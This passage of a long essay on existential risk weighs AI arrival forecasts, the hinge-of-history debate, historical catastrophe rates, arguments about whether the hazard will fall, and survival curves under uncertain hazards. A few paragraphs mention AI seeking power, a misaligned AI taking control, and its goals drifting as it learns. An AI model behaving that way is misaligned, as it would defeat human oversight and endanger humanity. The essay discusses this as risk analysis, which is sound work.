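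The forecasters also extrapolated from the length of coding tasks and from AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. They find this somewhat encouraging but admit that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster on the project, thought the model was too confident and lowered its probabilities to 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

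An Automated Coder might soon help to build transformative AI, but it would not itself be transformative AI. The project separately forecasts AI that matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Its current forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so a government that slowed development would push the real dates back without proving the forecasts wrong.

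The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a broader and more demanding event. It defines AGI as commercially available AI that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. In April and May 2026, respondents forecast when most members of the survey's panel would agree that such a system exists.

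The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a median of 2047. These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree before 2100, so the experts' overall chance by 2050 is about 40%, and their overall median is in the late 2050s.

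In a question closer to transformative AI, participants in the same survey rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale of technologies. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance to an impact comparable to agriculture's and 11% to one comparable to the rise of humans. Together, these give about a one in three chance of civilisation-wide change by 2040, well before the experts' date for AGI. This suggests that forecasts depend nearly as much on which event is being forecast as on who is forecasting it.

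If the chance of failure is the same whenever AI arrives, the share of AI risk that falls before a given date equals the share of the arrival probability that falls before it. If Automated Coder counts as the arrival, at least 80% of the AI risk would fall before 2035 on Halstead's numbers, with a sharp peak in the next few years. If the arrival is instead AGI as defined in the Forecasting Research Institute's question, only about a quarter of the risk to 2100 would fall before 2039 on the experts' numbers, and the risk would be spread broadly around the middle of the century.

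The arrival forecasts are also unstable. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) shows that nearly every forecaster who revised their date during 2025 moved it later, while everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Kokotajlo's median moved by more than a year in about three months. An estimate of the year of peak risk that depends on such a forecast will shift with it, so the exact year is unreliable.

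### The hinge of history

There is also a more general reason to doubt that the decisive period is now. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argues that people alive today are very unlikely to be at such a hinge, at least as he defines it. Parfit, by contrast, wrote that "we live during the hinge of history" and called this humanity's "most dangerous and decisive period", though he thought people would come through it if they behaved wisely over the coming centuries.

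He defines a time as influential if someone who spends a given amount of resources directly at that time, rather than investing them for later, can expect to do a lot of good. He argues against the claim that people alive now are among the most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live.

Suppose a trillion trillion people are still to come, and you start by assuming you are equally likely to be any of them. Your chance of being among the million most influential is then one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it is one in a hundred million. To raise even that to 10%, you would need evidence that favours your being among them by about ten million to one. MacAskill notes that a randomised trial with a just-significant result provides evidence of about three to one, and the case that people today are among the most influential consists of informal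 arguments.

He adds that a conclusion like this should make people suspicious of their own reasoning, just as someone who sees a pack of cards dealt in perfect order should conclude that nobody shuffled it. People notice the importance of events around them more easily than that of events they will never see. In ancient China, Li Si told the ruler of Qin that his chance to unify the world was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

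Some people reply that the present is unusual. The world economy has been growing at about 3.5% a year, which can't continue for long by historical standards. Even at 2% a year, after 10,000 years output would be 10¹⁹ times today's world economy for every atom in the galaxy. Rapid growth can therefore last for only a small part of a long history, and we live in that part. If particular inventions decide humanity's future, people are more likely to discover them during a period of rapid invention.

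MacAskill considers this the strongest argument on the other side. He says that if someone thinks it at least 10% likely that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth, they should raise their probability that the present is among the most influential 10,000 years from one in a million trillion to at least 10%. But growth could stay fast for several centuries, so the argument doesn't single out this century.

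Humanity's early position is further evidence. Everyone still lives on one planet, where a single disaster could reach them all, and any given sum of money is a larger share of the total than it would be in an interstellar civilisation. MacAskill thinks this too should change our estimate substantially. Ord goes further and proposes a starting probability that already favours earlier people. MacAskill objects that this rule gives different answers depending on which group one counts, and that it would have implied that the most influential people very likely lived in the past. He would rather treat the features of an early period as evidence than build them into the starting probability.

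Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, thinks the starting probability is tiny because MacAskill's hypothesis differs from Parfit's. In MacAskill's version, being at the hinge requires that humanity survives and spreads through the galaxy. If you knew you lived at such a hinge, preventing extinction this century wouldn't be urgent, because you would know it wasn't going to happen. In Parfit's version, preventing extinction is urgent because survival is in doubt.

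Mogensen repairs this by requiring only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which makes the starting probability much higher. Let N be the number of people who now exist or will exist, in millions. The chance of being among the million most influential people is the average of 1/N over all possible futures, and futures with few people contribute most to that average. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, that possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000. This is small, but thirteen orders of magnitude larger than one in a million trillion.

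Someone who thinks the 10% assumes the very danger in dispute could use a 0.1% chance instead, and the result would still be about eleven orders of magnitude larger than MacAskill's figure. His starting probability therefore depends on being almost certain that humanity won't end soon, so using it to argue for that conclusion would be circular.

A century's influence does not depend only on how dangerous it is. People living in an extremely dangerous century might be unable to do anything about the danger, and MacAskill himself says that a dangerous period matters for action only if people can reduce the danger. A safe century could still be very influential if people then settled on values that lasted for millions of years.

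MacAskill also argues from the growth of knowledge. An educated European in 1600 knew nothing of most existential risks, accepted slavery as natural and believed in werewolves. MacAskill thinks such a person would have done better to pass their money on to us, and that we should likewise expect our successors to know more than we do. Mogensen replies that earlier people shape everything later people can do, and that the argument depends on an unclear line between spending and investing. Even if MacAskill is right, his argument doesn't show how dangerous the coming decades are, because greater knowledge would make later people more effective whatever the hazard in either period.

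MacAskill estimates existential risk this century at about 1%. As a yearly rate, that is nearly nine times the ceiling of 1 in 87,000 for natural risk. He can doubt that we are at the hinge of history and still think that the present is far more dangerous than most of the past. The hinge argument gives no estimate of the risk and is useful mainly as a warning against arguments that one's own time is uniquely important.

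### What past catastrophes suggest

Historical records offer a more direct argument for a low present risk. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (Vasco Grilo, 2024) uses estimates of the share of the world's population killed in conflicts each year from 1400 to 2000. It fits curves to the deadlier years and extends them to a year in which everyone dies.

Grilo's result depends heavily on which years he used. Fitting a curve to the deadliest 48% of years gives an extinction risk of about 0.012% a year, almost the same as an earlier estimate by the researcher Stephen Clare. Using only the years in which conflict killed at least about 0.1% of the population gives roughly 0.001% a year, and using only the 32 deadliest years gives about 1 in 110 billion a year. Grilo prefers the last figure because the death tolls in those years are the closest to extinction. He concludes that the risk is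 astronomically low before considering anything specific about modern weapons.

But even in the worst year in Grilo's data, conflicts killed about 1% of humanity, so the curve has to extend a hundredfold beyond anything observed. The data are also unreliable. The compiler of the catalogue guessed that it captures perhaps 3–5% of conflict deaths in 1400, and Grilo scaled up the early figures to match. This correction shifts the deadliest years from the two world wars to the Thirty Years' War. When he tried about a hundred other types of curve, the typical estimate of the hazard was zero, but some curves implied around 5% a year. He rightly rejects those, because at that rate humanity would almost certainly not have survived the six centuries.

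In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, the computer scientist Steinhardt counted 11 wars, famines and epidemics since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. That is about a 2% chance of such an event each year. In his data, a catastrophe ten times as deadly is about ten times as rare, which gives a 0.2% chance each year of an event that kills 10%. The evidence for the second figure is thin, because only two events on his list killed more than 10%, the Black Death and the Plague of Justinian, and both came before 1500.

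Extending Steinhardt's pattern to the death of everyone, which he doesn't do, would give a risk of 0.02% a year, or 1 in 5,000. This is almost three times the most cautious upper limit on natural extinction risk, and a species facing it every year would have almost no chance of lasting 200,000 years. The comparison is loose because conditions since 1500 differ from those of prehistory, but it suggests that the pattern stops holding before extinction. The steep end of Grilo's curve suggests the same. Killing the last isolated communities is much harder than killing the same number of people in crowded cities.

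The obvious reply is that new technologies have no comparable record. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) points out that nuclear weapons, and the tools for coordinating their large-scale use, are products of the last century, and that further breakthroughs will probably make more devastating weapons possible. Grilo answers that weapons also improved between 1400 and 2000, and that his data still imply a tiny risk. This is some evidence against the view that better weapons automatically raise the chance of extinction, but it does less to answer worries about a new kind of weapon, because nuclear weapons existed for only about the last 55 of his 601 years, and no one fought a full-scale nuclear war in that time.

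Humanity's survival since 1945 is also weak evidence. By the method that gave the natural ceilings, a risk of about 2.8% a year would have left humanity a 10% chance of surviving the 81 years from 1945 to 2026. That limit rules out very little, because Ord's estimate is only 0.18% a year. At his rate, the chance of surviving the period would have been about 86%, and at a tenth of his rate, over 98%. Survival so far therefore favours the lower rate only slightly.

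Steinhardt takes a middle position that seems more useful than either extreme. He thinks a technology's newness alone should not raise a forecaster's estimate of the risk far above the historical rate, since people have developed many technologies and none had caused a catastrophe by his definition. Forecasters should instead ask whether a new technology shares the features that made past catastrophes so large. Famines and climate shifts affected whole regions or the whole world from the start, diseases and invasive species copied themselves and spread, and armies were coordinated groups seeking land or power.

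Engineered pathogens would copy themselves, and nuclear weapons could have effects like those of a huge natural disaster. AI combines several dangerous features, since it can copy itself, adapt quickly, and potentially coordinate and seek power. This is a reason to take the chance of AI failure seriously even though there is no historical record. But a forecaster can't use the comparison to decide whether to multiply the chances of AI's arrival by 15% or by 1.5%.

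## Judging whether the danger will later fall

An acute window has to end with a large fall in the hazard. If the hazard is now 1 in 6 per century, as Ord estimates, it would have to fall about 2,400-fold for humanity to have an even chance of lasting another million years.

Evidence that the risk is high now doesn't show that it will later fall, and may even count against it. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad points out that people who think the risk is high usually blame new technology. Future technology will probably be far more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall has to explain why people will soon learn to control what they invent.

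Thorstad examines three explanations for why the danger would later fall, which appeal to growing wisdom, growing wealth and the settlement of space. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, called the hypothesis "probably false", but in his later paper he finds the arguments for it inconclusive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, accept his complaint that people had mostly asserted the hypothesis without arguing for it, and offer an economic argument in its favour.

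### Growing wiser

Sagan thought people had become powerful without becoming correspondingly wise, and would destroy themselves if that continued. Ord develops this idea by treating humanity as a single agent that is still very young and could grow up by acquiring "civilisational virtues" such as prudence, patience, compassion and unity. A group can have qualities that its members lack, so humanity as a whole might become more patient even if the average person did not.

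Thorstad replies that nobody has explained why these virtues should grow so much, or how their growth would cut the risk quickly. He estimates how much two of them could plausibly do. A government that looks after 5% of the world's people has reason to count only 5% of the harm from a global catastrophe. If all countries acted as one, they would count all of it, so unity could make reducing the risk at most twenty times as important to those in charge. For a country with over 15% of the world's population, the increase would be less than sevenfold.

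If the hazard fell by the full factor of twenty, from 1 in 6 to about 0.8% per century, humanity would have an even chance of surviving roughly 8,300 years. That would be a great improvement, but far from lasting safety. The real fall could well be smaller, because a government that cares twenty times as much will use the cheapest safety measures first, and each further dollar will then reduce the risk by less.

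But unity could reduce the risk in a way that Thorstad's calculation leaves out. States build dangerous weapons partly because they fear one another. Unity would remove that motive and also give people a stronger reason to be careful. For dangers that come mainly from rivalry, the effect could be much more than twentyfold.

Voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are. Some countries have tried citizens' assemblies or commissioners who speak for future generations, and these have drawn more attention to climate change. But Thorstad doubts that they could get mostly impatient voters to accept great sacrifices for people in the far future.

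He concedes that several virtues together might be enough. If patience also reduced the hazard twentyfold, for example, the combined factor would be 400, and humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 166,000 years. But these factors are guesses. The argument from wisdom gives a reason to hope that the hazard will fall, but no indication of how much.

### Growing richer

The argument that growing wealth will reduce the danger is more exact. Economists have proposed that pollution follows an "environmental Kuznets curve", rising as a poor country industrialises and falling once it is rich. Extra consumption matters less to people who already have a lot, and they have more to lose. Aschenbrenner's *Existential risk and growth* (2020) applies the same idea to existential risk.

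In his model, some people work on producing consumption goods and others on producing safety. Writing C for the output of consumption goods and H for the output of safety, the hazard is

hazard = δ × C^ε × H^(−β)

The constant δ sets the overall level of the hazard, ε is how strongly consumption raises it, and β is how strongly safety lowers it. If ε is 1.2 and β is 1, the hazard rises by about 58% when consumption and safety both grow tenfold. If consumption grows only fivefold and safety grows fiftyfold, the hazard falls by about 86%. Growth therefore makes the world safer only if people put a rising share of their effort into safety.

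According to Clancy, a rich society would "pivot to safety" because each extra unit of consumption adds less to people's welfare, while a higher chance of survival keeps its full value. Accepting slower growth in return for less risk therefore becomes worthwhile. In Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard can then rise for a time before falling towards zero. People today may be living near the peak, advanced enough to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it. But Aschenbrenner also finds that catastrophe may be unavoidable if the hazard rises steeply with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish quickly.

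Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for an acute window, but he objects to it on several grounds. People who think the present risk is high mostly fear misaligned AI and engineered pathogens, and these dangers come more from advancing technology than from consumption. Replacing consumption with technology in the formula could change the result, because technology is an input to both sectors of the economy.

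He also doubts that moving workers and researchers into safety work always reduces risk. To be fully safe from asteroids, people would need to be able to deflect them. But a system that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it, and Ord, among others, thinks developing such a system would be a bad idea.

#### The later version

Trammell and Aschenbrenner replaced the original model with one in which technology drives the hazard, and they say that it withstands Thorstad's criticism. Let A be the level of technology, which also sets how much people could consume. Society chooses a fraction x of that amount to consume, and gives up the rest for safety by banning risky production methods or paying for things like pandemic detection. The hazard is then

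hazard = δ × A^α × x^β

Here α and β are new constants. If x stays the same, better technology always raises the hazard. Suppose α is 1, β is 2, and technology doubles. The hazard doubles if people consume the same fraction as before, but it halves if they keep their consumption at its old level, because that halves x.

The second result depends on assuming that β is larger than α. Otherwise, people couldn't lower the hazard even by putting all the gains from new technology into safety, and catastrophe would be inevitable unless consumption fell to zero. This assumption is close to the point in dispute, since someone who expects future inventions to be very hard to make safe could reject it while accepting the rest of the model.

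Whether people buy enough safety depends on another number, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, a 1% rise in consumption matters less and less as people get richer, and the hazard eventually falls exponentially, which gives humanity some chance of never suffering a catastrophe. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls too slowly to leave any such chance, and if γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate from economics.

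In their simulation, technology grows by 2% a year and the hazard today is about 0.1% a year. The hazard rises until about 2049 and then starts to fall, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. They chose some of the inputs to make the curve easy to read, so the simulation isn't a forecast.

The simulated fall is also slow. Three centuries after the peak, the hazard is still about a quarter of its highest level. Of the 35% total risk, a little under 14 percentage points come in the next hundred years and about 21 come later. The economic argument can therefore be right about the general shape of the curve even if most of the risk comes after this century.

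The fall also depends on continued growth. If technology stopped advancing, the hazard would stay at the level it had reached. MacAskill's calculation about atoms in the galaxy suggests that 2% growth can't continue for even ten thousand years. If growth stopped two thousand years from now, the simulated hazard would remain at about 0.005% per century. Humanity would not be permanently safe, but could expect to last roughly two million more years.

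#### Would anyone choose the best policy?

In the model, a planner balances consumption against safety optimally. Thorstad objects that safety is a global public good, so each country would rather leave the work to others. He adds that short election cycles and cognitive biases lead governments to neglect the distant future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner can partly answer this, because their planner need not care much about the distant future. In their simulation, the planner discounts it by 2% a year. They admit that bad policy could weaken or reverse their results.

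A rough calculation shows how much the public-good problem could matter. Suppose the world consists of twenty equal countries, each looking after only its own people. A country that gives up some consumption bears the whole loss but reduces the global hazard by only a twentieth as much as if all twenty had done the same. With the numbers from the simulation, the hazard would keep rising for about another century, to roughly nine times the original peak. The chance of surviving indefinitely would fall from 65% to a few per cent.

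This is too gloomy as a prediction, since real countries sometimes cooperate, but it does suggest that the argument from wealth depends on some of the unity Ord hopes for. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's early draft, a commenter made the related objection that a state may spend on dangerous technology because it fears being conquered, no matter how high its consumption is. More wealth wouldn't remove that fear, and could pay for a larger arms race.

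There is little sign yet of a shift towards safety in AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that a planner acting for everyone would pay a great deal to avoid extinction from AI, even if the risk were low, and might refuse to develop transformative AI if the risk couldn't be brought to zero. The paper concludes that actual spending is far too small. Such underspending is consistent with the early part of a Kuznets curve, but also with a world that will never choose the best policy.

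The danger may also come from developing a technology rather than having it, as with an experiment that carries a one-time risk. In that case, stopping all development would be safest. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) argues that stopping is not safe if dangerous technologies already exist, because growth brings technical solutions and a greater willingness to pay for safety. On their account, the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

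### Spreading through space

Sagan believed that every civilisation must eventually travel into space to survive. The astronomer Milan Ćirković goes further and argues that settling space is humanity's only real prospect of long-term survival. A disaster that killed everyone on Earth would not kill people living elsewhere if they could live without supplies from Earth.

Space settlement protects people only from dangers that stay local. Suppose a single world faces a 10% risk of destruction per century, including 2 percentage points from dangers that would destroy every settlement at once. Adding a second world with independent local risks lowers the chance of losing both in a century to about 2.7%. With a third, the chance of losing all of them falls to about 2.1%. Further worlds barely help, because the shared dangers keep the total from falling below 2%.

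Asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions are local in this sense, but they make up very little of the risk in most estimates. Ord puts all natural risks together at 1 in 10,000 over the next century and climate change at about 1 in 1,000. Removing both would reduce his total of 1 in 6 by less than 1%.

The larger dangers might spread between planets. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligent machine could take control of Earth and then fail to deal with a few colonists on Mars. He finds it just as hard to believe that people who could kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could not also carry it to other planets.

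He seems right about AI, but too quick to reach his conclusion about disease. The journey to Mars takes months, so symptoms of many infections would appear before a ship arrived, and a settlement could refuse to let anyone land. To reach the settlers, a pathogen would have to stay hidden for an unusually long time, or someone would have to deliver it on purpose. A nuclear winter on Earth wouldn't reach Mars. But a settlement that still needed spare parts or medicine from Earth would die later from the same catastrophe.

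The distances between stars offer better protection. If nothing can travel faster than light, people in one star system might have years to prepare for a disaster spreading from another. Thorstad accepts this, but thinks humanity will take many millennia to settle that widely. Settling other star systems could therefore lower the risk in the distant future without making the present period of danger short.

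An interstellar civilisation would also face dangers of its own. Some writers expect the settlement of space to cause wars, and the long delays that give people warning would make it hard to inspect a distant settlement or enforce a treaty there. News from a system a hundred light years away would be a century old when it arrived.

Spreading to more settlements lowers the risk from local disasters but raises the risk from anything that a single settlement could do to everyone. Suppose people live in 10,000 star systems, and each system has a one-in-a-million chance per century of releasing something able to destroy all the others, such as hostile machines that copy themselves and spread. The combined risk would be about 1% per century, giving the civilisation a 50% chance of being destroyed within about 7,000 years. Whether spreading out helps overall depends on whether such weapons are possible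 and whether settlements can defend themselves.

### Aligned AI and enforced treaties

Space is one of seven mechanisms on Carl Shulman's list, which the EA Forum entry on the time of perils quotes in full. He also expects wealth and technology to protect people from natural disasters, and cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation to stop biological attacks. Countries that stay out of a nuclear war could use advanced technology to survive the nuclear winter. Local production would make supply chains short enough to rebuild after a disruption.

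Those defences address particular threats, but his last two mechanisms are much more general. AI that shares human goals would block attacks by AI that doesn't, and advanced technology would let policies stay stable for extremely long periods. For example, the same AI police force could enforce a ban on wars of mass destruction for billions of years.

Asked how aligned AI could hold off hostile AI so reliably, when even a small failure rate might leave a risk of 1–5% per century, Shulman replied that a hostile AI could grow explosively today because so many resources are unused. Once aligned AI had grown to fill the available space, a newcomer would be hugely outnumbered and have no special advantage. States could prevent war with each other by jointly building and inspecting the systems that enforce their treaties.

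Shulman put the remaining risk at around one in a million per century, leaving aside exotic possibilities such as someone switching off a simulation that we live in. That would be about 170,000 times lower than Ord's figure for the next century. Shulman's argument doesn't require certainty that risk will fall this low, because even a 50% chance of it makes the average future very long.

His claim that the world will bounce around until it settles into something stable explains how the hazard could fall without any steady improvement. Suppose that each century brings a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance of entering a permanently safe state, and that otherwise nothing changes. Humanity then has a two-thirds chance of ending up safe. Averaged over the futures in which humanity is still alive, the hazard is 10% in the first century, about 8% in the second and 0.6% in the tenth. It falls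 because a growing share of those futures have already become safe.

But a stable state can itself be an existential catastrophe. An AI police force that can enforce a good treaty for billions of years could keep a dictator in power for just as long. If a third of the stable states in this example were permanent tyrannies, humanity's chance of a good outcome would drop from 67% to 44%, even though the hazard would still fall over the centuries.

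The AI might also become misaligned. Growiec and Prettner warn that an AI's goals may change as it develops or learns important new facts. They also describe futures in which a misaligned AI takes control and people die out much later, perhaps after the AI gains some new ability. These futures add to the risk of the acute window if a catastrophe is dated by its point of no return, but to the later hazard if the forecast covers only extinction.

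Thorstad's paper gives good reasons to doubt that wisdom, wealth or space will bring the hazard down quickly, but it leaves open whether AI could end the time of perils. He sets that possibility aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions to settle in one paper. This limit is reasonable but large, since Ord considers AI the main danger of the acute window and Shulman considers it a main way out.

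### Reasons to expect lasting risk

Shulman wrote his list in September 2022 as a comment on an essay that argues the opposite view and gives three reasons to think the hazard will stay well above zero.

One reason the danger might not fall is that threats linger. People have to guard against nuclear weapons for as long as the weapons or the knowledge to build them exist. The same may be true of AI that starts out safe but that someone could later steal or corrupt.

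Another reason to doubt that the danger will fall is that people keep inventing new threats. Nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and advanced AI all appeared within about a century, and several more centuries of research could produce dangers that nobody can yet identify.

Dangerous technologies also become easier to obtain. Gene-editing tools have already made some biological work cheaper and simpler. If the number of people able to build a deadly pathogen rises from a thousand to a million, the total risk stays the same only if each of them becomes a thousand times less likely to build one. Adding more states or laboratories has a similar effect. For example, increasing the number of nuclear rivals from two to twenty raises the number of pairs that might go to war from one to 190.

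The essay uses this to estimate how long humanity will last. It starts with a present risk of about 1 in 1,100 a year, or roughly 1 in 10 per century. The risk stays at that level for a hundred years, falls to 1 in 10,000 a year over the next hundred, and then remains there. This gives an expected future of 8,200 years, containing about a trillion people.

The final hazard determines nearly all of that figure. At 1 in 10,000 a year, the average wait for a catastrophe is 10,000 years, and the earlier risk shortens the expected future only a little. At Shulman's one in a million per century, the average wait would be 100 million years. The calculation therefore can't help anyone choose between the two views, because its result depends almost entirely on the final hazard they assume.

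The reason for choosing 1 in 10,000 is also weak. The essay treats it as unrealistic that the present could be more than ten times as dangerous as normal, although its author later describes the risk estimates as weak. If the present risk is 1 in 1,100 a year, it is about eighty times the 1 in 87,000 ceiling on natural risk. The hazard would then have risen by much more than a factor of ten, so a fall of more than a factor of ten can't be ruled out just because it would be large.

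The three pressures are more persuasive than the number. Some people suggest that new threats may eventually run out because there may be a limited number of important technologies left to discover. If a hundred dangerous inventions remained, each with a 1% chance of ending humanity when it arrived, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving them all, and no more would follow. Existing technologies would still need guarding, however, and cheap access would make that harder. Shulman responds that detection and enforcement will improve faster than the means of attack. That may be true of pathogens if sensors and sterilisation become cheap enough to use everywhere, but nobody has shown it for weapons that don't yet exist.

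### Three histories of the hazard

Someone who accepts that the risk is high now could believe that it has always been high, that it recently became high and will stay so, or that it is high only for a while. Each of these is a claim about a long stretch of time and needs its own support. In an online discussion, a reader of Thorstad's work objected to treating a continuing hazard as the default and demanding special evidence from anyone who expects a fall.

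Humanity's long record of survival all but rules out a hazard that has always been high. The other two possibilities both involve a jump from a low hazard to a high one, which is already surprising, and differ only in whether the hazard then stays high or later falls. The reader concluded that giving a later fall less than a 10% chance requires strong arguments that the hazard will stay high, not just a lack of strong arguments that it will fall.

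Another participant thought this was too generous to the acute window. The hazard might trend upward, rise and fall over long periods, or change suddenly but rarely, and in each case a high hazard is fairly likely to persist. Thorstad also disputes a narrower claim than "the hazard will fall at some point", since he doubts that it will fall both soon and very far. The first reader conceded having overlooked long swings, but still thought that general considerations alone couldn't justify extreme confidence that there is no acute window.

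The first reader also proposed a thought experiment in which you go to sleep now and wake up in the forty-first century. Before learning anything else about that world, would you expect it to be as dangerous as this one? Most people probably wouldn't, but finding humanity still there is itself strong evidence that the danger has fallen. Suppose you initially thought it equally likely that the risk was 20% in every century or 20% in each of the first two centuries and zero afterwards. Humanity has about a 1% chance of lasting twenty centuries in the first case and a 64% chance in the second. On waking, you should therefore be about 98% confident that the danger had passed, even though you had put the chance that it would pass at only 50% before going to sleep.

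## Extending the risk curve beyond this century

Published estimates of existential risk offer little help in estimating the chance that humanity survives to the forty-first century. Most surveys stop at 2100, and Ord's 1 in 6 covers only the hundred years to 2120. Any figure for a later date depends on an assumption about how the hazard changes.

### Four curves that agree about the first century

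The four curves below all give a 1 in 6 risk in the first hundred years. In the formulas, t is the number of years from now and S(t) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe for that long.

- Curve A has a constant, known hazard of 0.182% a year, so S(t) = (5/6)^(t/100).
- Curve B also has a constant hazard, but nobody knows its size. The forecaster's guesses about it average 0.2% a year and follow an exponential distribution, which gives S(t) = 1/(1 + 0.002t).
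- Curve C has a risk of 1 in 6 in each of the first two centuries and 0.01% per century after that. Beyond 200 years, S(t) = (5/6)² × 0.9999^((t − 200)/100).
- Curve D has a yearly hazard that doubles every century, so S(t) = (5/6)^(2^(t/100) − 1).

| Cumulative risk after | 100 years | 200 years | 300 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: constant and known | 17% | 31% | 42% | 84% | almost 100% |
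| B: constant but unknown | 17% | 29% | 38% | 67% | 95% |
| C: high for two centuries, then low | 17% | 31% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| D: doubling every century | 17% | 42% | 72% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Curves A and C are identical for the next two hundred years, so we could not tell them apart even with a perfect forecast of that period. But humanity's chance of surviving a thousand years is 16% on curve A and 69% on curve C.

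The far end of curve D is too extreme to take literally, with a hazard of about 61% a year in the tenth century. But if the hazard stopped rising after five centuries, the thousand-year figure would hardly change, because humanity has only about a 1 in 285 chance of surviving those five centuries on this curve.

Curve C's later hazard matters over very long periods, even though the curve looks flat in the table. A commenter on Thorstad's 2022 essay pointed out that a risk of 0.01% per century makes it practically impossible to survive for ten billion years. Over a million years, that risk lowers the chance of survival on curve C from 69% to about 26%.

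There could also be more than one dangerous period. *How bad would human extinction be?* proposes that humanity will face several "great filters". The time of perils is the special case in which there is only one. If a second two-century window as dangerous as the first came within the thousand years, the risk on curve C would rise from 31% to 52%.

### Averaging over an unknown hazard

The derivation of curve B starts with a known constant hazard of k per year, for which the chance of surviving t years is e^(−kt). A forecaster who doesn't know k has to average this chance over all the values k might have, weighting each value by its probability.

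Curve B uses the weights 500e^(−500k). They average 1/500, or 0.2% a year. Low hazards are likelier than high ones, and there is a 37% chance that the hazard is above the average. Multiplying each survival chance by its weight and adding up the results gives

S(t) = ∫₀^∞ 500e^(−500k) × e^(−kt) dk = 500/(500 + t) = 1/(1 + 0.002t)

After a hundred years, this equals 5/6, as required. The average hazard has to be slightly above curve A's 0.182% because, for a given average, uncertainty about the hazard lowers the risk. A hazard known to be exactly 0.2% would give an 18% risk in the first century, rather than 1/6.

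If humanity is still alive t years from now, the expected annual hazard will be 1/(500 + t). It falls from 0.2% now to 0.1% after five hundred years and 0.067% after a thousand, even though the true hazard is constant.

The expected hazard falls because high-hazard worlds are less likely to survive. A world with a hazard of 0.5% a year has less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years, while a world with a hazard of 0.05% a year has a 61% chance. People alive after a thousand years are therefore probably in one of the safer worlds, and the chance that their hazard is above 0.2% a year is 5%. In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) describes this as a gain in evidence and compares it to watching a radioactive atom with an unknown half-life. The longer the atom lasts, the stronger the evidence that its half-life is long, although its stability never changes.

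Ord traces the method to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined drawing balls from an urn, replacing each one, without knowing what share of them were black. If all n draws so far have been white, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next ball is black. If each century is a draw and four have passed safely, the risk is 1 in 6 in the next century, 1 in 7 in the one after, and so on. The chance of surviving ten more centuries is then 5/6 × 6/7 × … × 14/15, or 1/3. This matches curve B, which is the forecast of someone who has seen four safe centuries and knows nothing else.

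Someone who applies Ord's 1 in 6 to every century is using curve A. In a discussion of *Existential risk modelling with continuous time Markov*, a commenter objected that Ord's estimates already include uncertainty about the hazard, and that ignoring this makes the risk build up too fast. Over a thousand years, the two curves differ by 17 percentage points.

The size of the correction depends on how the forecaster spreads probability across possible hazard rates. Ord treats every rate between zero and some maximum as equally likely. If the maximum is about 0.38% a year, chosen to match a 1 in 6 risk in the first century, the thousand-year risk is 74% instead of 67%.

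Over much longer periods, the chance of survival depends almost entirely on how much probability the forecaster gives to hazards close to zero. Ord shows that if the hazard is certain to be above some minimum, the expected hazard eventually stops falling. Adding a minimum of 0.01% a year to curve B, while keeping the first century's risk the same, raises the thousand-year risk by only about two percentage points, but it cuts the chance of surviving a hundred thousand years from about 1 in 200 to about 1 in 4 million.

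#### Weitzman's discount rates

The same mathematics applies to discounting in economics. Economists value a benefit t years away by multiplying it by e^(−rt), where r is the discount rate, but nobody knows the right rate for the distant future. Martin Weitzman averaged this factor over the possible rates and found that the effective rate falls towards the lowest one as the benefit gets further away. If rates of 1% and 5% are equally likely, the effective rate is about 2.8% over ten years, 1.7% over a century and 1.07% over a thousand years.

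Shulman cited Weitzman's result to support his own argument about a 50% chance of lasting safety. Futures with a high hazard soon end, and after that the chance of survival depends on the safe ones.

An average hazard is therefore a poor guide to the distant future. If the hazard is known to be 0.01% a year, the chance of surviving ten thousand years is 37%. If there is instead a 1% chance that the hazard is 1% a year and a 99% chance that it is zero, the average is the same, but the chance of surviving that long is 99%.

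In 2004 the economist Christian Gollier pointed out that Weitzman's result reverses if one averages the future value of money invested today instead of the present value of a future benefit. The averaged factor is then e^(rt), and the effective rate rises over time towards the highest possible rate. With the same rates of 1% and 5%, the effective rate is about 4.3% over a century and 4.9% over a thousand years. Since neither method was obviously wrong, the conflict became known as the Gollier–Weitzman puzzle. Most economists who have worked on it think something like Weitzman's conclusion is right, but they disagree about why and under what conditions.

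This dispute does not affect curve B. By the ordinary rules of probability, the overall chance of surviving is the average of the chances in each possible world. Averaging e^(kt) would instead give the average of one divided by the chance of survival, which is not a probability. Gollier's objection matters only when someone uses an uncertain hazard as a discount rate to compare costs and benefits at different dates.

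### Forecasting from age alone

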